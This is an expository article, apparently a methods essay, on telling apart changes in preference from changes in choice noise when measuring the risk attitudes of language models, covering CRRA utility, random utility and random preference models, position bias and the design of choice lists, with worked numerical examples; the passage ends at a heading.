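# Separating preference change from choice noise when measuring the risk attitudes of language models

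## Why one change in choices has two explanations

Economists measure attitudes to risk by offering people a choice between a fixed payment and a gamble, which pays different amounts with stated probabilities. Researchers now give language models the same choices because people have begun to use these models to negotiate and give financial advice. A model's answers can depend on whether it writes out some reasoning first. If it takes the gamble more often after reasoning, its attitude to risk may have changed, or it may be following the same attitude more consistently. These explanations lead to different predictions about the model's later choices, but we can't tell which is right from how often it takes the gamble in a single choice problem.

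### Gambles, sure amounts and the curvature of utility

The expected value of a gamble is its average payoff, with each outcome weighted by its probability. A 50% chance of 20, and otherwise nothing, has an expected value of 10. Someone who takes a sure 8 over that gamble gives up 2 on average in exchange for certainty. The certainty equivalent of a gamble is the sure amount that the chooser values exactly as much as the gamble. A certainty equivalent below the expected value shows risk aversion, one equal to it shows risk neutrality, and one above it shows risk seeking.

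The usual account of risk aversion runs through utility, a number for how much an outcome is worth to the chooser. Suppose each extra unit of payoff adds less utility than the unit before. Then going up from 10 to 20 adds less than going down from 10 to 0 takes away, and an even chance of either is worse than keeping the 10. The more sharply the utility curve bends, the lower the certainty equivalent. A common formula for the curve has constant relative risk aversion (CRRA):

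u(x) = x^(1 − r) / (1 − r), with u(x) = ln x when r = 1

Here x is the payoff and r is the risk-aversion parameter. At r = 0 the curve is a straight line and the chooser is risk neutral. Positive values of r give risk aversion and negative values give risk seeking. For the gamble above, the sure amount has the same utility as the gamble when

c = 20 × 0.5^(1/(1 − r))

for any r below 1. That makes the certainty equivalent c equal to 10 at r = 0, about 8.4 at r = 0.2 and 5 at r = 0.5. (At r = 1 and above, the utility of receiving nothing falls to minus infinity, so the chooser would take any positive sure amount, however small.) "Constant relative" refers to proportions: if every payoff grows tenfold, the certainty equivalent grows tenfold too. Anyone who knows r can therefore work out c for gambles that nobody has offered yet, provided the formula fits the chooser.

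### Why answers vary on repetition

People sometimes answer the same question differently when asked again, which they would not do if they followed such a curve exactly. In *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, Agranov and Ortoleva (2015) had subjects choose between the same pairs of lotteries three times. When other questions separated the repetitions, 90% of the subjects changed some of their answers, and 71% did so even when they knew the repetitions came in a row. Nearly all the switching happened on questions where neither lottery was clearly better. *Experience and rationality under risk* similarly reports that subjects gave the same answer 70.8% of the time when asked again about choices very close to their own point of indifference.

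Choices become more consistent as the preference for one option grows stronger. *Stochastic heuristics for decisions under risk and uncertainty* describes this regularity across a wide variety of tasks, and most models of random choice build on it. But the regularity is rough. In Agranov and Ortoleva's data, differences in expected utility predicted switching only weakly, and most of the subjects who switched between back-to-back repetitions said they had done so on purpose, typically to hedge. In a later paper, *Ranges of Randomization* (2023), Agranov and Ortoleva let subjects set the odds of receiving each option. When the options were an even chance of $20 or nothing and a sure payment, subjects on average wanted to randomize for every sure payment from $5.30 to $11.90. So some of what looks like noise in people's choices may reflect a preference for randomizing.

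A language model's answers vary for a more mechanical reason. The model generates text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by dividing each one by a setting called the temperature, exponentiating the results, and rescaling them to sum to one. The software then draws the next token at random according to those probabilities. Raising the temperature spreads the probabilities more evenly across tokens, while lowering it concentrates them on the highest-scoring tokens. At a temperature of zero, the software always picks the token with the highest score.

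*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) shows that this rule is mathematically identical to a random utility model. In such a model, each option's value is a fixed part plus a random shock, and the chooser takes the option with the higher total. Here the logit score is the fixed part and the temperature is the scale of the shock. When the answer is a single letter, A or B, the log odds of A over B equal the gap between the two scores divided by the temperature.

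Temperature does affect choices in roughly this way. In one experiment in *Decision Aggregation under Quantal Response* (2026), a model had to infer from a ball's colour which of two boxes it came from, in 400 scenarios repeated 20 times each. The fitted choice precision, which measures how sharply choice probabilities respond to differences in value, was close to infinite at temperature 0, 13.25 at temperature 0.5 and 8.93 at temperature 1. Halving the temperature from 1 to 0.5 raised precision by about half. Under the softmax rule, precision would double if the score gaps tracked the value differences exactly and sampling were the only source of variation, so one of those conditions probably did not hold.

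The reasoning condition is the setting under which a model answers. *Do Language Models Mix?* (Foster, 2026), which studies whether models can randomize on purpose, uses a simple version. With reasoning off, the model must reply with only the letter of its choice, and with reasoning on, the prompt tells it to think step by step and then state its choice. Many newer models also have built-in reasoning, and users can often set its level of effort. Both kinds of reasoning produce a reasoning trace, the text that comes before the final answer. The scores for the final letter depend on the whole trace, and the software has sampled every token in it. Chance enters at many points, so the temperature setting alone no longer measures the noise in the final choice.

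### From 60% to 80%

Take a model that faces one choice between a gamble and a sure amount, many times, each time in a fresh conversation. Answering at once, it picks the gamble in 60% of its replies. After reasoning, it picks the gamble in 80%. A random utility model with logistic noise gives the probability as

P(gamble) = Λ(D/σ), where Λ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

D is the value of the gamble minus the value of the sure amount. The noise scale σ is the size of the random part, and choice precision is 1/σ. The log odds are the natural logarithm of the ratio of the gamble's share of choices to the sure amount's share, and they equal D/σ. When the gamble's share is 60%, the log odds are ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.405, and when it is 80%, they are ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.386.

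The log odds have grown by a factor of 3.42. The value difference D may have grown 3.42 times while the noise σ stayed the same, or D may have stayed the same while choice precision grew 3.42 times. Both may also have changed, by any two factors whose product is 3.42. These explanations cannot be separated because there is one equation with two unknowns. Ten thousand more replies to the same question would make the 80% estimate more precise but leave D and σ as uncertain as before.

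When the answer is a single letter, an experimenter could produce this shift without any reasoning by the model. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.29 changes a 60–40 split between the two letters to 80–20, even though the logits are identical. Someone who saw only the shares might still report that the model had become more willing to take risks.

### When the share crosses 50%

A shift across 50% is more informative. Suppose the gamble's share rises from 40% to 60%, so the log odds go from −0.405 to +0.405. Because the noise scale is always positive, D must have changed sign, which means the sure amount had the higher value before and the gamble has the higher value now.

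A change in noise cannot move the gamble's share of choices across 50%, even if the choice curve is not logistic, as long as the model adds a shock to the value difference D and the shock is symmetric around zero. The sum of D and the shock is then as likely to fall above D as below it, so the gamble is chosen more than half the time exactly when D is positive. More noise moves the share towards 50%, and less noise moves it away from 50% on the same side. A tremble, which is a fixed chance that the chooser ignores the values and picks at random, cannot move the share across 50% either. However, a share that stays on the same side of 50% may still have moved because D changed.

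*Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2018) proves that without any restriction on the noise, such as symmetry, choice shares reveal nothing about which option has the higher value. For example, the noise added to the gamble's value could average zero but be lopsided, with small negative values common and large positive ones rare. If the gamble has a slightly higher value than the alternative, it is then chosen less than half the time when the noise is large and nearly every time when the noise is small. A change in noise alone can therefore move the gamble's share across 50%, which cannot happen when the noise is symmetric.

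Lopsided noise can arise in simple cases. In an example from Alós-Ferrer and colleagues, the choice is between a sure 1 and a 5% chance of 20. The chooser has utility x^(1 − r), and r varies at random from one choice to the next, evenly between −0.4 and 0.6, which makes this a random preference model. The chooser takes the sure amount 60% of the time, yet the gamble has the higher utility on average, by about 0.05, because it is better by as much as 2.31 when r is low and worse by at most 0.83 when r is high. An analyst who assumed symmetric noise would conclude that the sure amount has the higher average utility. This disagreement depends on how utility is scaled at different values of r. Dividing by 1 − r, as the CRRA formula does, changes the average difference to roughly −0.25, which agrees with the analyst's conclusion. Even so, the 50% argument rests on an assumption about noise that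 the choice shares alone cannot confirm.

Position bias, a tendency to pick an option for its label or its place in the list, can let a change in noise alone move the gamble's share across 50%, even when the noise is symmetric. Suppose the bias adds 0.8 to the log odds of whichever option comes first, and the sure amount comes first. If D/σ is 0.4, the gamble's log odds are 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4, a share of 40%. If choice precision (1/σ) then triples while D and the bias stay the same, the log odds become 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4, a share of 60%, although the model values both options as it did before.

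The remedy is to show the gamble first in half of the trials and second in the other half. If the pull is equally strong in both orders, the average share again exceeds 50% exactly when D is positive. Averaging can hide a strong position bias, so it helps to look at the two orders separately first. Foster found that in a game whose payoffs left the models close to indifferent, the open-weight model Gemma 4, with reasoning on, chose the first-listed action in all 1,440 replies. The average over both orders was 50%, the same as random choice would give, although the model's choices were not random.

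Position bias may also change when a model reasons, which adds a third variable to the comparison. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) compared 20 models on risky choices and found that the order of the options affected conversational models but not reasoning models. Foster's result is probably consistent with this, since he found that with reasoning on, order mattered mainly where the payoffs left a model indifferent. Buchanan and Foster likewise found that moving an option could change the value a model attached to it, and that this instability affected the choices only near indifference. Unfortunately, choices near indifference are also the ones most likely to cross 50%.

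### A ladder of sure amounts

A single choice that stays on one side of 50% leaves the question open, but several related choices can settle it. A convenient set is a gamble that pays 20 tokens with probability 50% and otherwise nothing, against sure amounts of 5, 6, 7 and so on up to 15 tokens, a ladder that comes from Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, who asked about each amount 50 times. These tokens are an invented currency and have nothing to do with tokens of text. The probability of taking the sure amount s is

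P(sure) = Λ((s − c)/σ)

where c is the certainty equivalent and σ the noise scale, both in tokens. The value difference D from before is now simply c − s.

The probability that the model takes the sure amount follows an S-shaped curve as s increases, rising from near 0 to near 1 and passing through 50% where s equals c. The model takes the sure amount 73% of the time when s is one noise scale (σ) above c, and 88% of the time when s is two noise scales above. Raising c shifts the whole curve towards larger sure amounts without changing its shape, while lowering σ makes the curve steeper around the same midpoint. As σ approaches zero, the curve turns into a step, with the model taking the gamble whenever s is below c and the sure amount whenever s is above c.

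If the shift from 60% to 80% occurs at a sure amount of 9 tokens and σ starts at 1, then c starts at 9.41. The table shows the share of replies that pick the gamble at four neighbouring amounts, first at these starting values and then after each of the two changes that would produce 80% at 9 tokens.

| Sure amount | Start: c = 9.41, σ = 1 | Changed preference: c = 10.39, σ = 1 | Reduced noise: c = 9.41, σ = 0.29 |
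|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 80% | 92% | 99% |
| 9 | 60% | 80% | 80% |
| 10 | 36% | 60% | 12% |
| 11 | 17% | 35% | under 1% |

A higher certainty equivalent raises the gamble's share in every row. Less noise raises it at 8 and 9 tokens, which are below c, and lowers it at 10 and 11, which are above c. At 10 tokens, the predicted share is 60% with a higher certainty equivalent and 12% with less noise, and fifty replies are more than enough to distinguish the two.

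The answer matters because economists infer preferences partly to predict behaviour in new situations, and Mikaelson and colleagues want to measure the risk attitudes of models for the same reason. A move in c from 9.41 to 10.39 corresponds to a fall in r from about 0.08 to about −0.06, or from slight risk aversion to slight risk seeking. If CRRA utility describes the model, that change should carry over to other gambles, a prediction that may be wrong but can be tested. For instance, with 200 tokens at stake instead of 20, the certainty equivalent should rise from about 94 to about 104.

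Less noise can raise or lower the share of gambles, depending on the sure amounts offered. If an experimenter offered only the sure amounts of 8 and 9, the fall in σ from 1 to 0.29 would raise the average share of gambles from 70% to 90%, and reasoning would seem to have made the model more tolerant of risk. If the only sure amounts were 10 and 11 instead, the same fall in σ would cut the average share from 26% to 6%, and reasoning would seem to have made the model more cautious. The certainty equivalent would stay at 9.41 tokens in both cases.

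## Choosing a model of random choice

The ladder of sure amounts could separate a shift in preference from a change in noise because its formula specified where the noise enters. It added a shock, measured in tokens, to the gap between the sure amount and the certainty equivalent. Other models add the noise elsewhere, and the noise scale σ means something different in each. The choice of model matters even when data are plentiful, because some models make a change in risk aversion look like a change in choice precision.

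A chooser with CRRA utility is offered either a sure 8 or a gamble that pays 20 or 5 with equal chances. At r = 2, the utility of x is −1/x, so the sure 8 has a utility of −0.125. The gamble's expected utility is the average of −0.05 and −0.2, which is also −0.125, so the chooser is indifferent. It prefers the gamble if r is lower and the sure 8 if r is higher.

### Where each model puts the randomness

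The additive random utility model puts its shocks on the utilities of the options. Write A for the advantage of the sure amount, which is its utility minus the expected utility of the gamble. Then

P(sure) = F(A/σ)

where F is an S-shaped curve whose exact form depends on the shocks. The psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed normally distributed shocks in 1927, and economists call the result a probit model. Duncan Luce and Daniel McFadden developed the logistic form, F = Λ, which is also the softmax rule by which a language model samples its tokens. The two curves nearly coincide once σ is rescaled, so little depends on which one an analyst picks. It matters much more what A measures. If the analyst replaces the two utilities with the two certainty equivalents, as the ladder did, σ becomes an amount of money instead of an amount of utility.

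If P₀ is the probability under some other model, a tremble with chance τ changes it to

P(sure) = (1 − τ)P₀ + τ/2

The random preference model, which Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden set out for risky choice in 1995, moves the randomness into r, and the chooser follows each new draw without error. In the example it takes the sure 8 whenever the draw is above 2. If the draws follow a logistic distribution centred on r with spread σᵣ, then

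P(sure) = Λ((r − r*)/σᵣ)

where r* is the value at which the two options are equally good, here 2.

Nathaniel Wilcox's contextual utility model (2011) goes back to additive noise but rescales it for each choice problem. It divides the advantage A by the utility distance between the best and worst outcomes on offer:

P(sure) = F(A/(σ[u(best) − u(worst)]))

In the example, the best outcome is 20 and the worst is 5. A given advantage has less effect on the choice when the outcomes are far apart in utility.

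### Dominated options, larger stakes and repeated questions

Suppose a chooser with r = 2.5 takes the sure 8 in 60% of its replies. Each of these models can reproduce that share with the right amount of noise, so the share alone gives no reason to prefer one of them. Their predictions differ on other problems. The table shows what each model predicts, with the noise unchanged, when the sure amount falls to 4 and when every payoff is multiplied by ten.

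| Where the randomness sits | Sure 8 against 20 or 5 | Sure 4 against 20 or 5 | Sure 80 against 200 or 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added to expected utility | 60% | under 1% | 50% |
| Added to certainty equivalents | 60% | 11% | 98% |
| Tremble only | 60% | 40% | 60% |
| Random preference | 60% | 0% | 60% |
| Contextual utility | 60% | 3% | 60% |

An option is dominated if the alternative is at least as good whatever happens. The sure 4 is dominated because the gamble never pays less than 5. No value of r makes 4 the better choice, so a chooser in the random preference model never takes it. Additive noise allows the mistake but makes it rarer as the loss grows. A tremble allows it at the same rate however large the loss is. Bringing the first share down to 60% would require a tremble of 80%, and the model would then predict that the chooser makes this mistake 40% of the time, which is absurd.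 Analysts therefore normally add a small tremble to another model instead of relying on a tremble alone.

People sometimes choose dominated options. *Monotone Stochastic Choice Models* (Apesteguia and Ballester, 2015) reanalysed the choices of 253 Danish adults between pairs of gambles. In four of the 40 pairs, one gamble dominated the other. The random preference model could fit these data only with a tremble, and the estimated rate of dominated choices was about 5%.

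The last column of the table follows from how each model treats scale. Under CRRA utility, multiplying all payoffs by ten leaves r* at 2, so the random preference share does not change. The contextual utility share does not change either, because A and the utility range shrink together. With noise of a fixed size in money, the chooser becomes nearly certain to take the sure amount at high stakes, since the certainty equivalent is now 6.6 units below it rather than 0.66. With noise on expected utility, the chooser with r = 2.5 becomes almost indifferent because A shrinks while the noise stays the same size, which is the main problem with that model. Asking the same question at two levels of stakes is therefore a simple way to rule out some of these models.

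Repeating one question is less useful for telling the models apart. If each reply uses a fresh shock or a fresh draw of r, two replies differ with probability 2P(1 − P), which is 48% when P is 60%, whichever model is true. The models' predictions differ only across questions. A chooser whose only noise is trembling switches as often on easy questions as on hard ones. Additive noise and random preferences both concentrate switching near indifference, where Agranov and Ortoleva found it in people. If a chooser instead drew one r at the start of a conversation and kept it, its answers within that conversation would all fit a single r, but answers from different conversations would not.

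### Choosers who want to mix

All of these models treat variation as something that happens to the chooser. Some people vary their answers on purpose, as Agranov and Ortoleva's subjects did when they hedged. In a model by Fudenberg, Iijima and Strzalecki (2015), the chooser picks a probability p of taking the sure amount and pays a cost for being too definite. With one standard cost function, it maximizes

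pA − η[p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)]

The bracket is lowest at an even split and highest at certainty, and η measures how much the chooser dislikes committing to one option. Setting the derivative to zero gives ln(p/(1 − p)) = A/η, so p = Λ(A/η). This is the logistic random utility model with η in place of σ. An analyst who sees only choice shares cannot tell a noisy chooser from one that mixes deliberately, and so would report a taste for mixing as low choice precision.

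Separating them requires evidence other than the choice shares. In *Consciously stochastic in preference reversals*, Shi, Qiu and colleagues (2024) had subjects compare a bet with a series of alternatives. Each time, subjects could pay 0.10 yuan to name the option they wanted or let a computer pick one at random for free. Someone with a clear preference should pay, as long as the preference is worth more than the fee. Most subjects chose the free randomization for some range of alternatives. The fee, though small, also removed a loophole in earlier designs, where subjects could randomize in their heads and then state the result as a choice.

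In the same experiment, subjects chose nine times between a 70% chance of 24 yuan and a 25% chance of 80 yuan, and they also valued each bet separately. Shi and colleagues fitted one curve to the repeated choices and another to the ranges over which people randomized, but no single curve could reproduce both. If the same holds for language models, a noise scale measured from direct choices may not apply to valuations.

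A language model that answers in a fresh conversation cannot see its earlier replies, so it cannot mix deliberately by alternating between options, as a person can. It would have to randomize within a single reply. A chooser that mixes as a hedge gains nothing from sometimes taking a dominated option, but the cost function above still gives that option a small probability because the function never makes complete certainty optimal.

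### When more risk aversion predicts more gambling

A sensible model should predict that a more risk-averse chooser takes the safer option more often. Apesteguia and Ballester proved in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 2018 that the additive model on expected utility, the most familiar of the four, does not always do so with CRRA utility. This defect bears directly on the comparison of reasoning conditions.

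The next table shows the percentage of replies that pick the sure 8 over the gamble as r rises from 2 to 5. The additive model has a choice precision of 100 (σ = 0.01), and the other models have the noise that gave 60% at r = 2.5.

| r | Certainty equivalent | Noise on expected utility | Noise on certainty equivalents | Contextual utility | Random preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.00 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
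| 2.5 | 7.34 | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 3 | 6.86 | 57% | 67% | 69% | 69% |
| 5 | 5.94 | 50.3% | 78% | 86% | 92% |

As r rises, the certainty equivalent falls steadily, so the chooser likes the gamble less and less. But with noise on expected utility, the share of sure choices peaks at about 60%, near r = 2.47, and then falls back to nearly 50%. A share of 57% fits r = 2.17 and r = 3 equally well. An observed share of 65% fits no value of r unless precision is higher than 100.

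The cause is the way the CRRA formula scales utility. As r grows, the utility of every payoff above 1 approaches zero, so the utility distance between 20 and 5 shrinks from 0.15 at r = 2 to 0.019 at r = 3 and 0.0004 at r = 5. The advantage A of the sure amount grows as a fraction of that distance, from 0 at r = 2 to 15% at r = 3 and 35% at r = 5, which reflects the stronger preference. But the distance eventually shrinks faster than the fraction grows, so A rises from 0 at r = 2 to 0.0041 at r = 2.5, then falls to 0.0028 at r = 3 and 0.00014 at r = 5. As A falls, the shocks stay the same size, so they increasingly determine the choice. At r = 5, the model even predicts that the chooser takes a sure 4 over this gamble 48% of the time, although the gamble pays at least 5.

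Apesteguia and Ballester prove a more general result. If a chooser with low risk aversion prefers one gamble, a chooser with high risk aversion prefers the other, and neither gamble dominates, then above some level of r the predicted share of the riskier gamble increases with r. The proof covers CRRA utility and constant absolute risk aversion (CARA), under which adding the same amount to every payoff leaves preferences unchanged. It holds for any independent, identically distributed shocks, logistic or not.

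The turning point can also come at a moderate value of r. One pair from the Danish experiment offers an even chance of 3,850 or 100 against an even chance of 2,000 or 1,600, and its turning point is at r = 0.29. Larger payoffs bring the turning point closer to the point of indifference. Multiplying every payoff in the example of the sure 8 by 100 moves it from r = 2.47 to about 2.15.

### How a change in r can look like a change in precision

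The limit of 60% no longer holds if precision can rise along with r, and a fitting program will raise it automatically. Suppose that a chooser's noise applies to its certainty equivalents and always has a σ of 1 unit of money. To match its choices between the sure 8 and the gamble, the model with noise on expected utility needs a precision of 162 at r = 2.5, 405 at r = 3 and about 14,700 at r = 5. The estimated precision grows ninetyfold between r = 2.5 and r = 5, although the chooser has become more risk averse but no more consistent. If r had changed because a language model reasoned before it answered, an analyst would wrongly report that reasoning had made the language model much more precise.

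The Danish data show the same pattern. When Apesteguia and Ballester fitted the additive model to all subjects, estimated precision was 0.275. It was 4.6 for the more risk-averse half and 129 for the most risk-averse fifth, though the last estimate had a standard error nearly as large as itself. In the random preference model, precision hardly changed across the same three groups, at 2.5, 2.8 and 2.7. Fixing precision at its whole-sample value caused the opposite error in the additive model, which then put r for the most risk-averse fifth at 0.71, barely above the 0.66 for the whole sample. The random preference model, with its precision also fixed at the whole-sample value, gave 1.92 for that fifth.

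Precision in units of utility is not comparable between two conditions with different r, and forcing it to be equal distorts the estimates of r. This is probably the strongest practical reason to express noise in money or as a fraction of the outcome range when trying to separate noise from preference.

### Remedies and what they cost

Apesteguia and Ballester recommend random preferences. A higher central r shifts the whole distribution of draws upward, so the share of the safer option can only rise. However, the model needs a tremble to account for choices of dominated options. It also needs either a tremble or some risk-seeking draws to produce variation when two options have equal expected values, because every risk-averse draw prefers the safer one. Computation is harder with several random parameters. Instead of finding a single indifference value r* for each pair, the analyst must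 find the whole boundary of indifference and work out how much probability lies on each side. Conte and Hey (2018), in *Rehabilitating the Random Utility Model*, report from experience that this is often difficult.

Random preferences can also look like probability weighting, where the chooser treats small chances as larger than they are or large chances as smaller. *Random Expected Utility and Certainty Equivalents* (Wilcox, 2016) showed this for simple valuation tasks. For example, a chooser might have an r of 0 half the time and 0.5 the other half, and value gambles that pay 20 or nothing. Its average certainty equivalent would be 1.1 when the chance of winning is 10%, 7.5 when it is 50% and 17.1 when it is 90%. Fitting a single r to each average would give 0.21, 0.29 and 0.33. The chooser would seem less risk-averse when the chance of winning is small, even though it never distorts a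 probability.

Noise on certainty equivalents is simpler and works well when one option is a sure amount. As r rises, the gamble's certainty equivalent falls while the sure amount's value stays the same, so a higher r always predicts more choices of the sure amount. The method works poorly when both options are risky and share the same worst outcome. An extremely risk-averse chooser considers almost nothing but the worst outcome, so both certainty equivalents approach it, the difference between them vanishes, and the predicted choice shares return to 50%.

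Contextual utility solves the problem for the cases Wilcox had in mind, where both gambles use the same three outcomes and have the same average, but one is more spread out. It can fail when there are more outcomes. Apesteguia and Ballester give an example with two gambles that both average 50. The first pays 50 with probability 90%, and 0 or 100 with probability 5% each. The second is riskier and pays 10 or 90 with probability 40% each, and 0 or 100 with probability 10% each. Yet contextual utility predicts that a chooser with r = 0.9 takes the riskier gamble more often than one with r = 0.7.

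The last remedy is a utility function that is linear in its risk-aversion parameter. The usual example is mean-variance utility, which is the expected value minus ω times the variance. Quadratic utility is another. A then changes at a constant rate as ω rises, so it never reverses direction. But variance penalizes outcomes above the mean as well as those below it. The gamble on 20 or 5 has a mean of 12.5 and a variance of 56.25, so at ω = 0.2 it is worth only 1.25, and the chooser would prefer a sure 4 even though the gamble never pays less than 5. Because the preference itself favors the dominated option, lowering the noise makes that choice more frequent.

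### Are some random utility models safe?

In *Stochastic Monotonicity and Random Utility Models*, Keffert and Schweizer (2024) think the critics were right about noise on expected utility but asked too much of other models. They consider two gambles with the same worst outcome, 4. Otherwise, one pays 10 and the other pays 9 or 12 with equal chances. The chooser prefers the safer gamble once r exceeds 4.91. They measure the strength of that preference by how much they would have to add to every outcome of the riskier gamble to make it as good as the safer one. This amount is greatest at r = 6 and then shrinks, because a very risk-averse chooser cares almost entirely about the worst outcome, which is the same in both gambles. If the preference really weakens, a model that brings the choice shares back towards 50% may be correct, and the pair is a poor one for measuring risk aversion.

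They therefore require the share of the safer option to rise with r only in pairs where the strength of preference rises too. These pairs include every choice between a gamble and a sure amount and, if utility is CRRA or CARA, pairs of two-outcome gambles with matching probabilities, as in the Danish experiment. A random utility model that adds its shocks to the compensating amounts meets this requirement. Noise on certainty equivalents meets it with CARA utility, or when one option is a sure amount. It fails with CRRA utility and two risky gambles, quite badly in some standard experimental pairs.

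Conte and Hey defend even the additive model on expected utility. They argue mainly that nobody estimates r from a single choice with the precision already known. Using the gambles from the Danish experiment, they simulated 1,000 data sets each from the additive model and the random preference model, and estimated r, precision and a tremble together. When they fitted the model that had generated the data, they recovered the true r, which was 0.661 for additive noise and 0.752 for random preferences. When they fitted the additive model to data from random preferences, they estimated r as 0.676 instead of 0.752. The correct model also fitted clearly better in both cases, so with enough varied gambles the data can help researchers choose between the models.

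This answers the claim that r is impossible to estimate. It doesn't address the problem of comparing precision, since all the simulated choosers had the same r. Conte and Hey also describe the turning back as a property of CRRA preferences, which the random utility model rightly captures. That is hard to accept because, as Keffert and Schweizer note, multiplying utility by any positive number, even one that depends on r, changes where A turns but leaves every preference as it was. In a newer paper, *REDRUM*, Conte and Hey (2026) accept that imposing one noise scale on sets of tasks whose utilities have different effective scales may cause distortions, and they find that making the noise modestly more flexible restores stable estimates. Keffert and Schweizer found much the same across people in the Danish data. The estimates of r bunched together when everyone shared one noise scale, but mostly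 agreed with those of other models when each person had a separate scale.

Sung and Wincelberg's *Risk Aversion Reversals* (July 2026) shows that separate noise scales do not remove the problem. In their example, Anne has r = 0.8 and Bob has r = 0.3, and Anne's choices are less noisy. Offered a sure 10 or an even chance of 4 or 16, Anne takes the sure amount 65% of the time and Bob 62%, as one would expect. Tripling all the payoffs raises Anne's share to 69% and Bob's to 74%, so Anne now gambles more often than Bob even though she is more risk-averse. The same reversal could occur between two reasoning conditions of one language model.

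Sung and Wincelberg prove that if two choosers have different CRRA parameters, or different CARA parameters, reversals of this kind exist for every pair of smooth additive noise curves, however different the curves are. Reversals still exist if the noise varies continuously across choice problems or is applied to certainty equivalents instead. (With equal noise on certainty equivalents, choices between a gamble and a sure amount cannot reverse, so the reversals must come from pairs of risky gambles.) Reversals are unavoidable if the ratio of the two utility functions' second derivatives, the less risk-averse chooser's over the more risk-averse one's, has no upper limit. For CRRA parameters a > b, the ratio is (b/a)x^(a − b), which grows without limit as the payoff x grows.

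They propose changing the utility function instead of the noise model, for instance by using a mixture of two CRRA functions. At high payoffs the less curved part of the mixture dominates for both choosers, so the ratio levels off. With a mixture, however, a single number no longer describes the chooser's attitude to risk, and certainty equivalents no longer grow in proportion to the stakes.

These results conflict less than they seem to, because they address different questions. Conte and Hey ask whether r can be recovered from a given set of gambles, and it usually can. Sung and Wincelberg ask what the fitted model predicts for other gambles, where it can reverse the order of two choosers. These reversals require large enough payoffs. Within a fixed range, say from 5 to 20, the ratio stays finite and a reversal need not occur. A comparison of reasoning conditions is therefore more reliable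 at the stakes offered than at stakes ten or a hundred times larger.

### Which model for which data

For one gamble against a ladder of sure amounts, a logistic curve around the certainty equivalent c, with noise scale σ, is enough. Each reasoning condition should have its own c and σ, both in units of payoff. If the choice shares level off before they reach 0% and 100% at the ends of the ladder, the model should also include a tremble. This approach doesn't require a utility function, so it avoids the problem with CRRA. The analyst can convert c into r afterwards.

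An experiment that offers several different gambles against sure amounts needs a utility function to link the gambles' certainty equivalents, and CRRA is a reasonable start. The noise should still be added to the certainty equivalents. If the payoffs vary a lot in size, σ should probably grow with them, either in proportion to the stakes or through contextual utility. Repeating a few problems at larger stakes will show whether it does.

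Choosing a model is harder for pairs of risky gambles. When both gambles have two outcomes with matching probabilities, random preferences with a tremble are a good first choice, provided that some pairs include a dominated option to identify the tremble. An additive alternative uses Keffert and Schweizer's compensating amounts, and plotting these against r before collecting data shows which pairs are informative. An analyst should fit at least one model of each type. If random preferences and additive noise lead to different conclusions about whether reasoning changed r, the pairs offered are not enough to settle the question. Noise on CRRA expected utility is acceptable as a comparison, with separate precision for each condition, but the precision estimates should not be used as a measure of consistency.

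Sometimes the data are valuations, in which the language model names the sure amount it considers as good as the gamble. Averaging these valuations can lead to the confusion between noise and probability weighting that Wilcox described. Valuations are also a poor test of expected utility. Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026) studied tests for the common ratio effect, in which people switch to the riskier gamble when all the chances of winning shrink by the same factor. They proved that tests based on valuations are biased when choices are noisy, whereas a strict test based on paired choices is unbiased under the standard models. Repeated direct choices are better data when the experimenter can still decide what to collect.

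If the language model can see its earlier answers, or the prompt mentions that the question will be repeated, the model may be mixing its answers deliberately, and none of the noise models can rule this out. The experimenter can then offer an explicit coin toss as a third option and attach a small cost to choosing outright. Without such an option, it is safer to describe σ as the variability of the choices than as error.

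## Designing gambles so that noise does not pass for risk aversion

Many studies of risk attitudes do not fit a noise model. They offer a list of choices, count how often the chooser takes the safer option, and treat a higher count as more risk aversion. But noise also changes the count, in a direction that depends on the amounts offered, as the ladder of sure amounts showed.

### How a list turns noise into a preference

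Suppose a model has a certainty equivalent of 8 tokens (r = 0.24) for a gamble that pays 20 tokens or nothing with equal chances. An experimenter has it choose between the gamble and each of nine sure amounts, from 2 to 10 tokens. Without noise, the model takes the gamble against 2 through 7, takes the sure 9 and 10, and splits evenly at 8. Its safe share, the share of all replies that take the sure amount, is 2.5/9, or 27.8%. With a noise scale of 2 tokens, the model makes mistakes in both directions. But six of the amounts are below 8 and only two are above it, so the model has more opportunities to take a sure amount by mistake than to take the gamble by mistake, and its safe share rises to 32.5%.

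If reasoning cuts σ from 2 to almost zero, the share of safe choices falls and the model seems less risk averse. On a list from 6 to 14, the same cut makes the model seem more risk averse.

| Sure amounts offered | Safe share at σ = 2 | Safe share at σ near 0 | Apparent change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 10 | 32.5% | 27.8% | Less risk averse |
| 4 to 12 | 50% | 50% | None |
| 6 to 14 | 67.5% | 72.2% | More risk averse |

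The certainty equivalent is 8 tokens throughout. An analyst who converted the noisy safe shares into switching points would get 7.6 tokens from the low list and 8.4 from the high one. For the same model, these correspond to r values of 0.29 and 0.20, respectively.

Completely random answers give a safe share of 50% on any list. A tremble pulls the share towards 50% in exact proportion to its size. If an error-free chooser would take the safer option in k of n rows, a tremble with chance e changes the expected number to

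k + (n/2 − k)e

The effect of noise added to values is less predictable, because this noise mostly affects rows close to indifference. Suppose the only sure amounts are 7 and 15. Without noise, the model chooses the gamble over a sure 7 and a sure 15 over the gamble, so its safe share is 50%. At σ = 2, it takes the sure 7 in 38% of replies and the sure 15 in 97%, which raises the safe share to 67%. To balance a list against this kind of noise, the experimenter has to match both the number of rows on each side of indifference and their distances from it.

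A balanced list keeps the share of safe choices steady when noise changes, so that share can't be used to measure the noise. Two lists skewed in opposite directions make the noise measurable through the gap between their safe shares. In the table, the average of the low and high lists is 50% before and after the cut in σ, while the gap widens from 35 to 44 percentage points. If the lists lie symmetrically around the certainty equivalent, noise changes the gap but not the average.

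### The Danish lists

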